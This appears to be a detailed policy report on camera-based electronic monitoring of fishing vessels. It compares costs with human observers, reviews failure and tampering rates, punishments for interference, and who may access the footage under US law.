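The cameras and computer are the cheapest item. Prices outside New England were higher. Sylvia, Harte and Cusack, in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Costs of Electronic Fisheries Monitoring*, a report for the Environmental Defense Fund, found averages of $10,595 for equipment and $3,012 for installation in figures from North America, Europe and Australia. Even at those prices, equipment and installation come to about $2,700 a year over five years. Maintenance costs far more, because the New England estimate allows for a technician to visit the boat every four weeks. Boats that fish for only part of the year would need fewer visits.

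Storage costs depend on how long a trip lasts and how quickly reviewers must be able to open the files. In New England, keeping video ready to view for three months accounted for up to 7 per cent of the small boat's total and 12 per cent of the large one's, while archiving it for the next 14 months accounted for less than half a per cent. For boats catching Pacific whiting, the National Marine Fisheries Service, or NOAA Fisheries (NMFS 2015), estimated the cost of each trip with all the video reviewed. Storage came to $125 of about $432 for boats that landed their catch ashore, whose trips lasted about two days. For boats that delivered to processing ships at sea, whose trips lasted about 13 days, storage came to $1,720, more than half the total and nearly six times the cost of watching the video.

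In the same estimate, transferring the data by posting a hard drive cost $3 for a trip that ended ashore. Administration cost $82, or 19 per cent. The New England table leaves out most of the government's own administrative costs.

Owners also bear costs that are not invoiced. Cape Cod Commercial Fishermen's Alliance's *Exploring Electronic Monitoring* calls these soft costs, mainly the fisher's time and effort, and criticises programme designers for adding features that fishers do not need. The New England crews told Tokunaga and colleagues that they spent longer sorting fish but did not hire anyone extra. They had to ice undersized fish, most of which went for bait or to the dump, and dumping typically cost 10 to 15 cents a pound. Those fish also used up quota.

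### How many days a boat must fish

Suppose that cameras cost an owner F dollars a year however little the boat fishes, plus e dollars for each day at sea, and that an observer costs o dollars a day. A year with D days at sea then costs F + eD with cameras and oD with an observer. The two are equal when

days at sea = F / (o − e)

In the New England estimate, the fixed cost, F, is $15,112 for equipment and servicing. The other costs come to about $512 per day at sea for both the small boat and the large one. NOAA Fisheries' *A Preliminary Cost Comparison of At Sea Monitoring and Electronic Monitoring* (2015) gives $710 a day for New England's at-sea monitors, the observers who check catches against quotas. Cameras therefore break even with monitors at 15,112 / (710 − 512), or about 76 days at sea.

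If reviewers watched only half of the trips, the small boat's daily camera cost would fall to about $379 and the break-even point to 46 days. This agrees with earlier work, cited by Tokunaga and colleagues, in which cameras were cheaper for every boat that fished more than 50 days. The table compares the small boat's camera costs with three daily observer rates: the West Coast's $500, New England's $710 and the 2014 average of $1,067 in Alaska's observer programme. The results are illustrative because the prices come from different years and camera costs vary between coasts.

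| Observer's daily rate | Break-even, all trips reviewed | Break-even, half reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | never | 125 days |
| $710 | 76 days | 46 days |
| $1,067 | 27 days | 22 days |

If an observer costs $500 a day, cameras with full review never become cheaper, because each extra day costs more with cameras than with an observer. The break-even point also depends on whose costs are counted. NOAA Fisheries did the dockside monitoring during the pilot, and leaving out that cost lowers the New England break-even with full review from 76 days to 36.

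The formula assumes that an observer would otherwise sail on every trip. Where the rules require observers on only a share c of days, their yearly cost is c × o × D, and the break-even point becomes F / (c × o − e). If c × o is smaller than e, cameras cost more however many days the boat fishes. With $710 observers on 18 per cent of days, an owner pays an average of $128 per day at sea, far less than either camera figure. For the small boat, which fishes 100 days a year, cameras cost as much as an observer on 93 of those days with full review, or on 75 with half the trips reviewed.

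### What the comparisons found

Sylvia and colleagues built a spreadsheet to compare costs for imaginary fleets, using prices up to September 2016. It included 12 types of cost, from programme management to lost fishing, and again the cheaper option depended on coverage. For 301 trawlers working from six ports, cameras and observers cost the same over five years when observers covered about 55 per cent of fishing and reviewers watched the same share of the video. Below that level, observers were cheaper because they had no fixed equipment cost. When observers had to cover only 10 per cent of days, cameras with a high review rate cost more than observers even if every boat fished every day of the month.

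From the literature and their own calculations, Sylvia and colleagues estimate that cameras cost between 50 and 150 per cent as much as observers. They had reliable prices for equipment, installation, maintenance and observers' days, but not for programme management, training or the costs to vessels. Their storage figures contain an error, because the average is below the lowest value in the range. Their spreadsheet is more useful for showing which conditions favour cameras than for predicting costs.

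NOAA's 2015 comparison of monitors and cameras used a hypothetical group of 20 New England groundfish boats making 2,000 trips a year. Monitors would sail on 18 per cent of trips, while cameras would record every trip. Reviewers would watch a fifth of the hauls, in practice one per trip.

| Yearly cost per boat | At-sea monitors | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the industry | $18,105 | $50,619 |
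| Paid by the agency | $13,515 | $9,440 |
| Total | $31,620 | $60,058 |
| Total per monitored trip | $1,757 | $601 |

Cameras would cost nearly twice as much as human monitors, not counting start-up costs of $87,475 a boat, but they would cover all 2,000 trips instead of 360. If the cost of monitors rose in proportion to the days they covered, the total costs of the two would be equal at about 34 per cent coverage by monitors. The industry's costs alone would be equal at about 50 per cent, because cameras reduce the agency's share and nearly triple the owners'. At the same prices, full coverage by monitors would cost owners about twice as much as cameras.

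NOAA Fisheries warned that the design made cameras look expensive, because technicians collected hard drives that crews could post and reviewers documented every discarded species. The comparison also includes no start-up cost for the monitor programme, which the agency had already paid to set up. An independent review for NOAA Fisheries (2015) added that the start-up cost per boat would probably be lower with 400 boats than with 20.

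In its other comparison that year, NOAA Fisheries (2015) reached the opposite result, estimating that cameras would be substantially cheaper than observers on trawlers catching herring and mackerel. This was in large part because reviewers would have less to do. According to the agency's summary of both comparisons, the video was meant to show net slippage, in which a crew releases fish from the net before bringing them aboard. Checking for slippage takes far less time than identifying and measuring discards.

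Existing camera programmes have mostly reported savings. Sylvia and colleagues collected figures from British Columbia showing that cameras cost $350 a day with a tenth of the video reviewed, compared with $708 for an observer. The fleet's monitoring system, including dockside checks, cost 3.2 per cent of the value of the landed fish in 2009, though the share ranged from under 1 per cent for some boats to over 20 per cent for others. A Scottish calculation estimated that, over ten years, one boat with cameras and an analyst would cost less than half as much as one observer.

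Sylvia and colleagues advise caution with all such figures, because observer programmes seldom report overheads or the cost of replacing staff who leave, and camera trials often omit overheads too. In Europe, ASCOBANS, an intergovernmental agreement on small whales and dolphins, tried to compare observer and camera costs across its member countries but received very little cost data from them.

Australia based its decision on a different calculation. Observers on its tuna longliners cost A$800,000, or about A$22,000 for each of the 36 boats later required to carry cameras in the eastern fishery, and less per boat if the western boats are included. Those observers watched only part of the fishing, so cameras recording every haul would lower the industry's bill only if they cost less than partial observer coverage. AFMA paid for the first installations, which spared owners the largest early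 cost.

### Where the "15 to 50 per cent" saving comes from

Supporters of cameras often say that they cost 15 to 50 per cent less than observers. This range appears in a brief by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), an American charity that wants cameras on high-seas fleets. The brief cites three studies, from Peru, Alaska and Denmark.

The figure of 50 per cent comes from the trial on small gillnet boats in Peru, where reviewers detected half of the turtle interactions. If observers recorded all of them, each recorded turtle cost about the same with cameras or observers.

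Pew puts the saving from using cameras instead of observers at 27 to 41 per cent for boats fishing for cod with pots in Alaska. The study's preliminary estimate, as Sylvia and colleagues report it, was $287 a day for cameras with 15 per cent of the data reviewed and $433 with 30 per cent, against $1,067 for an observer. Cameras therefore cost 27 to 41 per cent as much as an observer, and Pew seems to have mistaken that share for the saving, which would be 59 to 73 per cent.

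The Danish figure, 15 per cent, comes from a year-long trial on six gillnetters. *Observing incidental harbour porpoise Phocoena phocoena bycatch by remote electronic monitoring* (Kindt-Larsen, Dalskov and colleagues, 2012) reports that monitoring 811 days of fishing cost €80,100, or about €99 a day, including €61,200 for equipment and installation. If the equipment cost were spread over five years, the total would fall to about €38 a day. Students did all the reviewing at €16 an hour, whereas technical staff would have cost €36. With technical staff, the total is €121 a day if the equipment is charged to the trial year, or €61 if it is spread over five years. The daily cost therefore varies by a factor of three, depending on who reviews the footage and how long the equipment lasts.

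The Danish reviewers looked only for marine mammals and watched the video at 10 to 12 times normal speed. Kindt-Larsen and colleagues wrote that finding every seabird would have meant slowing it to four to seven times normal speed, which would roughly double the review time.

NOAA Fisheries' position that cameras save money in some fisheries and not in others is more defensible than a general discount of 15 to 50 per cent, which the three studies do not support. That range understates the savings in Alaska, and in the New England comparison cameras cost more than the monitors they would have replaced.

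### How the United States splits the bill

American rules generally separate the cost of collecting the data from the cost of running the programme. In New England, groups of boats that share a quota must hire and pay their own monitors or camera companies. NOAA Fisheries pays to approve their plans, certify the monitors, check the data and oversee the companies. The agency has also often paid part of the industry's share. It funded the at-sea monitors from 2010, and it offered to reimburse camera equipment, servicing and review for the 2021 and 2022 fishing years. The agency reported that it had provided about $27 million since 2006 to develop electronic monitoring and reporting, and it described who pays as one of the most discussed questions in the field.

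Sylvia and colleagues point out that it is easier for an agency to charge fishers for a new camera programme than to start charging them for an established observer programme. Fishers may therefore pay more for cameras than they did for observers, even if the total cost is lower. The agency's 2015 figures for New England show how far costs could shift to the industry.

In 2018 NOAA Fisheries circulated a draft directive on how to allocate the costs of cameras. West Coast fishers and their advisory committee replied that they could not tell what they would pay without clearer rules on the amount of video that companies would have to review and store.

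### The West Coast dispute over who reviews the video

Boats in the West Coast's quota fishery have had to carry an observer on every trip since 2011, and since 2015 they have paid the whole cost. In *Electronic Monitoring in the West Coast Groundfish Fishery*, Damrosch and Kauer (2021) put that cost at about $500 a day, including days spent only travelling to the fishing grounds. This could equal 30 to 60 per cent of what an average boat had left after its expenses. Owners also had to give 72 hours' notice to get an observer, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2015), which recommends fishing rules to NOAA Fisheries. NOAA Fisheries (2019) listed cutting the fleet's monitoring costs first among its objectives for allowing cameras.

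Damrosch and Kauer managed one of the first trials. Between 2015 and 2020, boats in California made 519 trips with cameras instead of observers, totaling 1,297 days at sea. Observers for those days would have cost about $650,000. The boat owners and the project's partners paid for the equipment and its upkeep, partly with grants. The government paid the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission, an interstate agency, to review and store the video, so the owners avoided most of the costs that rise with the amount of fishing.

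The permanent rules would end that arrangement. Each owner would hire a private company to review and store the video, and a second review would check the company's work. In April 2017 the industry asked the council to drop this third-party model because of its cost, and the council asked NOAA Fisheries whether the commission could remain the only reviewer indefinitely. That November the council accepted private companies as the only feasible way to proceed. Owners kept objecting to the price and to the lack of clear rules on keeping their footage confidential.

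The rule for whiting and fixed-gear boats came out in June 2019 and was due to take effect in January 2021. In 2020 the Pacific Fishery Management Council asked for a delay until 2022, so that the industry and the commission could work out how owners might pay the commission to do the review. In 2021 it asked for a further delay, to 2024 at the earliest. The council gives 1 January 2024 as the official start, nearly seven years after the industry first asked it to drop the third-party model.

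Private companies now review the footage, but federal money still pays for much of the work. According to NOAA Fisheries, the rate for 2026 is $100 per haul. The companies receive 65 per cent of this through the commission at first, and the rest later in the year if funds allow. If the money runs out, they may bill vessel owners for the difference. Owners may also have to pay for any review above the required minimum.

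The effect depends heavily on the gear. In the California trial, bottom trawlers averaged about six hauls a trip and fixed-gear boats about 17. At $100 a haul, video review would cost roughly $590 and $1,720 a trip. If the last 35 per cent never arrived, the companies could bill the trawler about $205 and the fixed-gear boat about $600. An observer at $500 a day would have cost $1,250 for an average trip of two and a half days. So without the federal money, a fixed-gear owner charged the full $100 a haul could pay more for video review than for an observer, although a company might charge less than the government's reimbursement rate.

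### A charge on the catch in Alaska

In Alaska, pollock trawlers pay a fee based on the value of their fish. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) set the 2025 fee at 0.12 per cent for trawlers in the full-coverage category, which would otherwise carry an observer on every trip. The fee covers collecting and maintaining data, reviewing video and approving vessel monitoring plans. NOAA Fisheries sets the rate by dividing the year's costs by the value of the catch. At the official price of 15 cents a pound, a boat that landed 10 million pounds would owe $1,800. Boats in the partial-coverage category contribute through the fee for the general observer programme instead.

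A fee based on the value of the catch is easier on a boat in a poor season than a daily rate or a charge per haul, because it falls with the boat's income. The fee is also low here because the pollock catch is so large. The same fixed costs would take a much bigger percentage of the catch value in a small fishery.

### The suspension in New England

Owners who invest in cameras also risk the government stopping the programme. NMFS's *Northeast Multispecies Fishery; Approved Monitoring Service Providers* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 8 April, confirms that the agency suspended the maximised-retention programme in the 2024 and 2025 fishing years. When the notice was published, the agency was still considering whether to run the programme in 2026 and had not invited companies to apply for the dockside work. The notice gives no reason for the suspension, which does not affect the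 audit design. The agency approved nine camera companies for that design.

The suspension leaves some of the New England cost estimates untested. Tokunaga and colleagues expected dockside monitoring to become cheaper once private companies took it over from NOAA staff. They also assumed that a boat would stay in the programme for five years and could spread the price of its equipment over that time. An owner who joined in 2023 and had to stop after one year would have needed to recover the whole price in that year or find another use for the cameras.

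### Russian owners ask for a trial first

In late 2025 Russia's agriculture ministry proposed compulsory audio and video recording on fishing vessels of at least 80 gross tonnes with engines of 55 kilowatts or more. In September 2026 the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs asked Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Patrushev to postpone the requirement and run a three-year voluntary trial first, according to Kommersant's *Улов выходит из объектива* (October 2026). The federal fisheries agency said it was considering the request and that there would be a transition period.

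Alexei Buglak, president of an association of pollock fishing companies, told Kommersant that equipping 1,050 vessels would cost 6.5 billion roubles. He put the cost for a small vessel at 6.2 million roubles, about a quarter of its average yearly revenue of 25 million. But 6.5 billion divided by 1,050 is also 6.2 million, so the small-vessel figure may be the average for all 1,050 vessels. Small boats might need fewer cameras, but many would also have to buy a satellite terminal, and some have no suitable place to mount one.

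Much of the industry's concern is about satellite links. Owners would have to send large amounts of data from places where the connection is often unstable, an expense most American programmes avoid by sending hard drives by post. Alexander Efremov, who runs the fishing group Dobroflot, said that there are too few people to analyse the recordings, that weight is hard to judge from a picture, and that using the footage to penalise crews would probably lead to disputes. He also said that the American system works only with constant control on board, including by inspectors, but this is not true of the West Coast boats that carry cameras in place of observers.

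A cost of 6.2 million roubles, spread over five years, would take about 5 per cent of a small vessel's revenue each year, not including the cost of reviewing and storing video. British Columbia's fleet paid 3.2 per cent of its revenue for its entire monitoring system, and even there the smallest earners could pay several times the average.

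## Tampering, breakdowns and catch handled out of view

A fishing vessel with a camera system may still return without a complete record of its catch. Sometimes the equipment breaks down, for example when the power fails or a hard drive becomes corrupt, or the crew neglect it by leaving salt on the lenses or sailing with too little space on the drive. Somebody on board may also deliberately interfere with the cameras, sensors or power supply. Even when everything works, the crew may handle part of the catch out of the cameras' view.

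A reviewer often cannot tell a breakdown from neglect or interference, because any of them can leave the same gap or unusable picture. If 20 minutes of video are missing from a haul, the cause could be a failing generator, a deckhand who switched off a circuit by mistake, or a skipper who did not want the haul filmed. A gap during hauling is not strong evidence of tampering. According to AFMA, the systems use most of their power while the crew are setting and hauling the gear, so a poor electrical supply could well fail just as fish are coming aboard. The reviewer also sees the footage weeks later, when a technician may already have replaced the faulty part.

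When video is missing, other records can help distinguish tampering from a breakdown. They may show whether the sensors kept logging during the gap, whether the system passed its test before the boat sailed, and whether the skipper reported a fault at the time. Repeated gaps on one boat show that something needs attention, but a loose cable would cause them too.

Catch handled out of view leaves no gap in the footage. A reviewer may watch a deckhand carry a fish out of the picture and be unable to tell whether it went into the hold or over the side. A count at the dock can sometimes settle this. If reviewers saw the crew keep 40 swordfish and dock staff count 35, five are missing. The comparison works only if someone has watched every haul of the trip, and it cannot reveal a fish that never passed in front of a camera.

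### How often footage goes missing

Published failure rates are scarce. The best come from the *Draft Analytical Document for a Regulatory Amendment* (2023) by the National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries). It covers the West Coast trials that preceded the permanent camera rules. About 5 per cent of trips had gaps in the video in 2015, 3 per cent in 2016 and 4 per cent in 2017. Most gaps lasted a few minutes and followed short power interruptions, and reviewers could generally still see the crew sort the catch. The table gives the agency's combined counts for the three years.

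| Type of fishing | Trips | Trips with gaps | Trips missing a whole haul | Trips with no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom trawl | 292 | 35 (12%) | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed gear | 209 | 16 (8%) | 1 | 1 |
| Midwater trawl, whiting landed ashore | 2,237 | 49 (2%) | 9 | 11 |
| Midwater trawl, other species | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of gaps is low mainly because whiting boats made four-fifths of the trips. About one bottom-trawler trip in eight had a gap, though the rate fell from 25 per cent of 24 trips in 2015 to 9 per cent of 159 trips in 2017.

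Eleven of the 12 trips with no video were lost on two corrupt hard drives, one in 2016 and one in 2017. Staff at the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission say that corrupt drives have since become rare. The agency writes that less than 0.01 per cent of trips lacked video of a whole haul, but its own counts put the share between 0.3 and 0.7 per cent. That is four trips a year, including those of boats that deliver to processing ships.

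These figures are nearly a decade old, and they count missing video, not video too blurred to use. No comparable rates were found for Australia, Alaska, New England, Europe or the Pacific tuna fleets. The Queensland Government's *Onboard camera field trial* describes tests that ended in December 2024 and covered six systems on 11 volunteer trawlers. Reliability varied between systems, and crews had to keep the lenses clean, but the summary gives no failure rate. The evaluators also concluded that having many equipment providers would complicate a wider rollout. AFMA, however, has since approved equipment from five suppliers for Commonwealth fisheries. Competition may improve the equipment, but technicians and reviewers will have more kinds of fault to recognise.

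The amount of footage lost to a fault also depends on how soon the crew hears about it. West Coast reviewers had to send feedback within three weeks of receiving a drive, and in 2023 the agency was considering a 60-day limit to reduce the cost of review. Boats keep fishing in the meantime, so a badly placed or clouded camera could spoil the footage from several more trips. Drives from boats that deliver whiting to processing ships held an average of 22.9 hauls each.

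### Defences in the equipment

*Vessel and first receiver responsibilities*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), contains the West Coast rules, which require a system that prevents tampering or, failing that, shows evidence of it. Evidence is the more realistic aim, because a seal on a control box will not stop a determined person from opening it, but a broken seal shows a technician that somebody has. A seal offers no protection against a dirty lens.

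The footage is encrypted, and according to *Electronic Monitoring Program*, AFMA's overview from the launch, only AFMA and its contractor held the keys. This should keep a crew from watching or editing the video before they mail the drive, although they can still lose or damage it.

The system sends health messages by satellite, including how much storage is left. AFMA planned to use these messages mainly to arrange repairs, but they also alert officials to a failure long before the drive arrives. If the skipper later describes what happened, officials have an independent record of when the failure occurred.

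Officials can then compare the gap with the boat's position. The vessel monitoring system (VMS) is a separate unit, so it may still show where the boat was. If the boat was heading straight for port, the cameras probably missed little, but if it was moving slowly back and forth over a fishing ground, they may have missed a haul. This is a good reason to be careful about AFMA's long-standing idea of replacing VMS with camera systems, because one power failure could then remove both the video and the track needed to check it.

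The check matters all the more because AFMA's launch rules called for auditing a random selection of the hauls on each drive. A haul that the system never recorded cannot be selected, so analysts can find it only by comparing the drive with the logbook or the VMS track.

Australian cameras miss anything the crew discard after recording stops. West Coast cameras have to record while fish from the trip are on board, until unloading begins. This covers later discards, but it produces far more video to store and films the crew for much longer.

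### What crews have to do

Under the launch overview, Australian crews were to repeat the pre-trip function test after each change of drive, after more than 14 days without use, and whenever they suspected a fault. The system logs the results, so an investigator can later see whether the system was working when the boat left port. West Coast skippers must also check that the drive has room for the whole trip's data and carry at least one spare that could hold all of it, so they have little excuse for a full drive.

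West Coast vessel monitoring plans address catch handled out of view by specifying where crews may discard it. The plan must include a diagram of the deck with any designated discard points, a picture from each camera, the number of crew who sort the catch, and the steps they will take if the system fails. On bottom trawlers, crews must follow the plan for every discard and log its estimated weight, the reason and, where possible, the species. Crews may discard fish for safety or because machinery has failed, but a reviewer who sees a fish leave the deck anywhere other than a designated discard point can still report a possible breach without knowing its species or what the skipper intended.

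The eCFR's *Prohibitions* lists tampering, sailing without testing the camera system, fishing when it isn't fully working, and sorting or discarding catch outside camera view as separate offences. This partly solves the problem of proof, because an officer who can show that a skipper sailed without a test does not have to show why a camera later stopped working. The list also covers bribing, threatening or harassing the people who service the equipment or review the footage.

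### Whether a boat with broken cameras may keep fishing

| Programme | System fails in port | System fails at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Owner books a repair and notifies AFMA to discuss the options | Boat may carry on unless it is in an area that requires full monitoring |
| US West Coast groundfish | No fishing with cameras alone unless the monitoring plan provides an alternative; owner may take an observer | Same rule, but an observer usually cannot join the trip |
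| US Atlantic longline | Boat may not leave without written permission from NOAA Fisheries | Skipper contacts the agency and follows its instructions, which may be to return to port |

The Australian launch rules were more explicit about failures in port. A crew could start a trip with a faulty system if they stayed out of the full-monitoring areas, had told the contractor and had a repair date. If the system failed during a trip, they could finish it under the same conditions.

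The Atlantic rule, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, makes the owner responsible for keeping the camera system running from departure to return. NOAA Fisheries can permit a boat to sail with a faulty system if it judges that the circumstances justify this. Once back in port, the boat must have a properly working system before it can fish with longlines again.

Australia's rule suits a programme that audits logbooks. If reviewers would have watched only a tenth of the hauls anyway, losing one trip does little harm to the estimates, and sending a boat home with an empty hold would be a harsh response to a failed camera. The West Coast agency, by contrast, needs a discard figure from every trip to deduct from each boat's quota. The review rate does not explain the whole difference, because Atlantic reviewers also aim to watch only a tenth of the hauls and the rules there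 are still strict. Regulators also differ in how much they worry about deliberate breakdowns. The Australian rule lets a dishonest skipper fish the rest of a trip without cameras, and it relies on prompt repair to keep this from happening often. AFMA does not accept that risk in the sea lion zones, where one unreported death could keep open a ground that would otherwise close.

### What authorities have punished

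Camera footage has contributed to prosecutions for fishing offences. A fisher from Lakes Entrance, in the Australian state of Victoria, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to two counts of mistreating sharks caught as bycatch, landing an illegal catch and keeping an inaccurate logbook. The court fined him A$4,000. AFMA had reviewed video from his boat while investigating incidents in May and June 2023 (AFMA 2025).

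New Zealand has also put cameras on fishing boats. The Ministry for Primary Industries (2025) announced a fine of NZ$16,500 for a longline company after video showed its vessel fishing without a tori line. The company had also made a false statement in a landing return.

The other case, off the Otago coast, shows how a crew can try to hide a death while the cameras are running. MacDuff's *Fisher's fine for unreported dolphin death not enough* reports that in February 2025 a camera filmed a net being cut and a dead Hector's dolphin sinking to the sea floor. The skipper answered "no" to the question about protected species in his catch report. He told officers that the animal was "just a dirty old shag or a seven-giller", meaning a cormorant or a shark. The court fined him NZ$5,000 for failing to report the death and NZ$10,000 because another of his boats had trawled in a closed area. He also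 forfeited both boats but paid NZ$14,460 to get them back.

A conservation group called this the price of doing business, while the industry body Seafood New Zealand said the case showed that the rules work. Whether such penalties deter skippers depends partly on the odds of detection. New Zealand officials reviewed 18 per cent of footage in the quarter to September 2025. If a skipper had an 18 per cent chance of being caught hiding a dolphin and the fine was NZ$5,000, the expected fine would be about NZ$900. The risk of losing the boat makes the expected penalty higher.

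Cases of interference are easier to find for position devices than for cameras. In December 2023 a New Zealand fisher was fined NZ$20,000 for deliberately disarming and removing his device, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries. *Tākaka fisherman who illegally removed monitoring device fined $20k, loses boat* (Neal, 2023) reports that he also forfeited the boat. In March 2025 another fisher there was fined NZ$34,000, out of a possible NZ$100,000, for failing to keep his device running. The judge had increased the fine because of other recent offending. His lawyer argued that the boat was "not invisible", since its navigation equipment had kept a track. The prosecutor replied that this equipment did not transmit in real time and that somebody would have had to board the vessel to get the data, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Fisherman fined $34k for breaches off Otago coast*.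 Officials likewise cannot use the data on a camera system's hard drive until the drive comes ashore.

British cases show how hard it is to tell why a tracking device has stopped transmitting. One skipper admitted switching off his tracking system but said he did it to hide his fishing grounds from other vessels. He had also failed to report two days' fishing. The UK government's notice *Fine of £26,677 imposed for fisheries offences* lists fines of £15,750 for the company that owned the boat and £5,250 for the skipper, plus sums based on the value of the catch. In another case, officers boarded a Northern Irish trawler in January 2022 and found that its tracking system did not appear to be working. The Marine Management Organisation's *Fishing vessel master and owner fined for fisheries offences* (2025) dates the sentence to July 2025, three and a half years later.

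American charges depend on whether the device worked rather than on motive. NOAA's *Civil Administrative Enforcement Actions for January 2024* (2024) lists proposed penalties of $16,000 in each of two Alaskan cases for operating without a working VMS. Its *Civil Administrative Enforcement Actions December 2021* lists a proposed penalty of $36,000 for a similar charge in a cod pot fishery. Owners can contest these penalties, so they may not have paid the full amounts.

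None of these cases ended in a conviction for tampering with a camera. That could mean few crews tamper, or that authorities can seldom prove it. A VMS unit that stops reporting is noticed quickly, but a reviewer who finds a camera outage weeks later may take it for another power cut.

### Who bears the loss when footage is missing

If authorities usually cannot prove why footage is missing, they could make every gap count against the vessel. In the West Coast programme, however, when reviewers have no video to check a logbook against, NOAA Fisheries deducts the discards the skipper logged. A skipper who has just caught a large amount of a scarce species therefore stands to gain from missing footage.

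The industry calls such a catch a lightning strike. In its 2023 analysis, the National Marine Fisheries Service argued that lightning strikes and gaps are both rare, so they are unlikely to coincide. Two strikes occurred during the trials in 2015 and 2016. In both cases, the captain logged the catch, the cameras recorded it and the boat delivered the fish. The agency concluded that gaps would probably have little effect on its discard figures as long as the fleet kept up its "compliance ethic".

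This is reasonable for accidental gaps. But a skipper who interferes with the system does so because of the catch, so the gap and the catch are no longer independent. The captains in both examples also knew the cameras were running, so their honesty doesn't show what they would have logged without video.

Under the opposite rule, the authority would assume the worst about an unrecorded haul, for example by deducting a high discard figure from the boat's quota. Skippers would then gain nothing from a gap in the recording, and owners would have a stronger reason to maintain their equipment. The West Coast rules do not go this far, and AFMA's guidance contains no such presumption.

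One objection to the rule is that it would punish crews for faulty equipment. Suppose that 4 per cent of trips have accidental gaps and that one skipper in 500 interferes with the cameras. Then 1,000 trips would produce about 40 accidental gaps and two deliberate ones, so the rule would penalise 20 honest crews for each dishonest one. Some of those crews could have prevented the gap by cleaning a lens or checking a cable, but nobody could expect them to foresee a corrupt drive. Because of just two such drives, the owners of the 11 West Coast trips would have lost part of their quota.

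The size of the deduction is also hard to choose. Suppose a boat normally discards 50 kilograms a haul and a lightning strike brings in 2,000. If the authority deducts the boat's average for a missing haul, an honest crew loses nothing, but a skipper who hides a strike still saves 1,950 kilograms of quota. If it deducts 2,000 kilograms, nobody gains from hiding a strike, but an honest crew with a broken camera loses 40 times what it probably discarded. An adverse rule is therefore better suited to ordinary discards than to the rare, large catches that give skippers most reason to interfere with the cameras.

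The West Coast programme has a more gradual remedy for boats that no longer meet its conditions. The agency first notifies the owner of the deficiencies. If they remain when it reviews the next trip, it can cancel the boat's permission to use cameras, and the boat must carry observers until the next authorisation period. Owners can also join a group whose members agree on their own rules for restricting or expelling a boat that does not comply. Skippers in the same port may know better than a distant reviewer whether a boat really has bad wiring.

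This approach does not require the agency to decide whether a gap was deliberate. A crew with one corrupt drive loses nothing, while a boat with repeated failures goes back to human monitoring. An honest owner with a fault that technicians cannot fix would still pay about $500 for each observer day, but the agency would again have an independent record of the catch.

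## Who owns the footage and who may see it

Once the drive reaches shore, someone there has hours of video of people at work and a precise record of where and how their boat fished. Fishers and officials often argue about who owns the footage, but ownership decides little about who can see or use it, because an owner may have to hand it over and a holder may not be free to use it. More useful questions are who holds the footage, who may use it and for what, who else can demand a copy, how long the holder must keep it, and whether an authority can use it to prosecute.

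Official guidance does not always distinguish owning the footage from having access to it. Under the heading "Who owns the data?", the Australian Fisheries Management Authority tells fishers that it reviews and stores the footage and that they can request their own, but it does not name an owner.

### In the United States, the law depends on who holds the footage

Three American laws apply to fishing footage. The Federal Records Act controls how long agencies keep their records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask for a copy of those records. Section 402(b) of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main fisheries law, makes the information that fishers have to submit confidential. In May 2022 NOAA Fisheries issued procedural directive 04-115-04, on how the three laws apply to raw video and sensor data. Denit (2022), in *NOAA Fisheries Updates*, summarised it for the regional fishery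 councils:

| Who holds the raw footage | Federal Records Act | Confidentiality under section 402(b) | FOIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA Fisheries | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| A contractor or grant recipient of NOAA Fisheries, on its own system | Does not apply | Applies, through the contract or grant | Does not apply |
| A company that vessel owners hire | Does not apply | Applies, through the programme's regulations | Does not apply |

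If a New England boat pays a company to store its video, nobody can get that video with a FOIA request. If the same video were on a government server, anyone could request it, though the agency might refuse. Under an earlier draft of the directive, which Alger (2021) presented to the Pacific council in *Applying Information Law to Electronic Monitoring Data in U.S Fisheries*, officials could have made a contractor's footage a federal record by writing that into the contract. Under the final directive, the storage system determines whether footage is a federal record, and by default the agency does not ask contractors to use a NOAA system.

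Officials can also view a company's footage remotely, to check its reviewers' work or see whether a crew followed the vessel monitoring plan. If they use any of it in official business, the agency has to obtain a copy, which may cover only one haul. Suppose a boat makes 20 hauls on a trip, and an official uses the video of one to correct the company's discard count. The agency's copy of that haul becomes a federal record, which the public can request under FOIA. The public can't use FOIA to get the original or the video of the other 19 hauls, which stay with the company even though officials can view them.

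This is an advantage of private review for vessel owners, including those on the West Coast who opposed it because of the price. It also means that a decision about who should pay for storage has made most of the footage unavailable through public requests.

### What a public request can obtain

Footage remains confidential once the agency holds it. Section 402(b) covers "observer information", which includes video, photographs and anything else an electronic monitoring system collects under the Act. The Marine Mammal Commission (2024), a federal body that oversees marine mammal policy, quoted this statutory definition in a letter to NOAA Fisheries. The agency may disclose observer information under a court order, for enforcement, or with the written permission of the person who submitted it. It may also publish summaries that do not reveal anyone's identity or business.

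In principle, officials could hide the identifying details in a video and release the rest. Alger warned that this could be slow and expensive and might leave the images almost entirely obscured. That warning is fair for video of a six-hour haul with a crew of five moving through the picture, but less convincing for a single still image of a dead animal on deck, which officials could often crop. Commenters on the draft directive also raised the difference between still images and video.

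*Confidentiality of Information* (National Marine Fisheries Service, 2024), a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, updated the 1998 regulations that put section 402(b) into practice. It covers information in the agency's custody, which for electronic files begins when they enter one of its secured networks. It also adds procedures for camera companies. A permit holder can authorise the release of observer information gathered on board for science and management. The rule's summary doesn't mention a similar power for the deckhands who appear in the footage.

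Some commenters objected that the rule limited public access, and the agency replied that Congress had required the confidentiality. The Marine Mammal Commission asked the agency to exclude records of marine mammal interactions from the definition of confidential information. The agency's list of the final rule's contents does not include this exclusion.

In 2022 the conservation group Oceana asked NOAA for images of the animals that California's halibut trawlers caught unintentionally. NOAA refused, arguing that the Magnuson-Stevens Act prohibited their release. Judge Josephine Staton of the federal court in Los Angeles ordered it to hand over 77 photographs, according to E&E News' *Judge rules NOAA must release bycatch photos from trawlers*. Oceana announced the ruling on 30 October 2025 in *Federal Judge Orders Release of Data and Imagery*.

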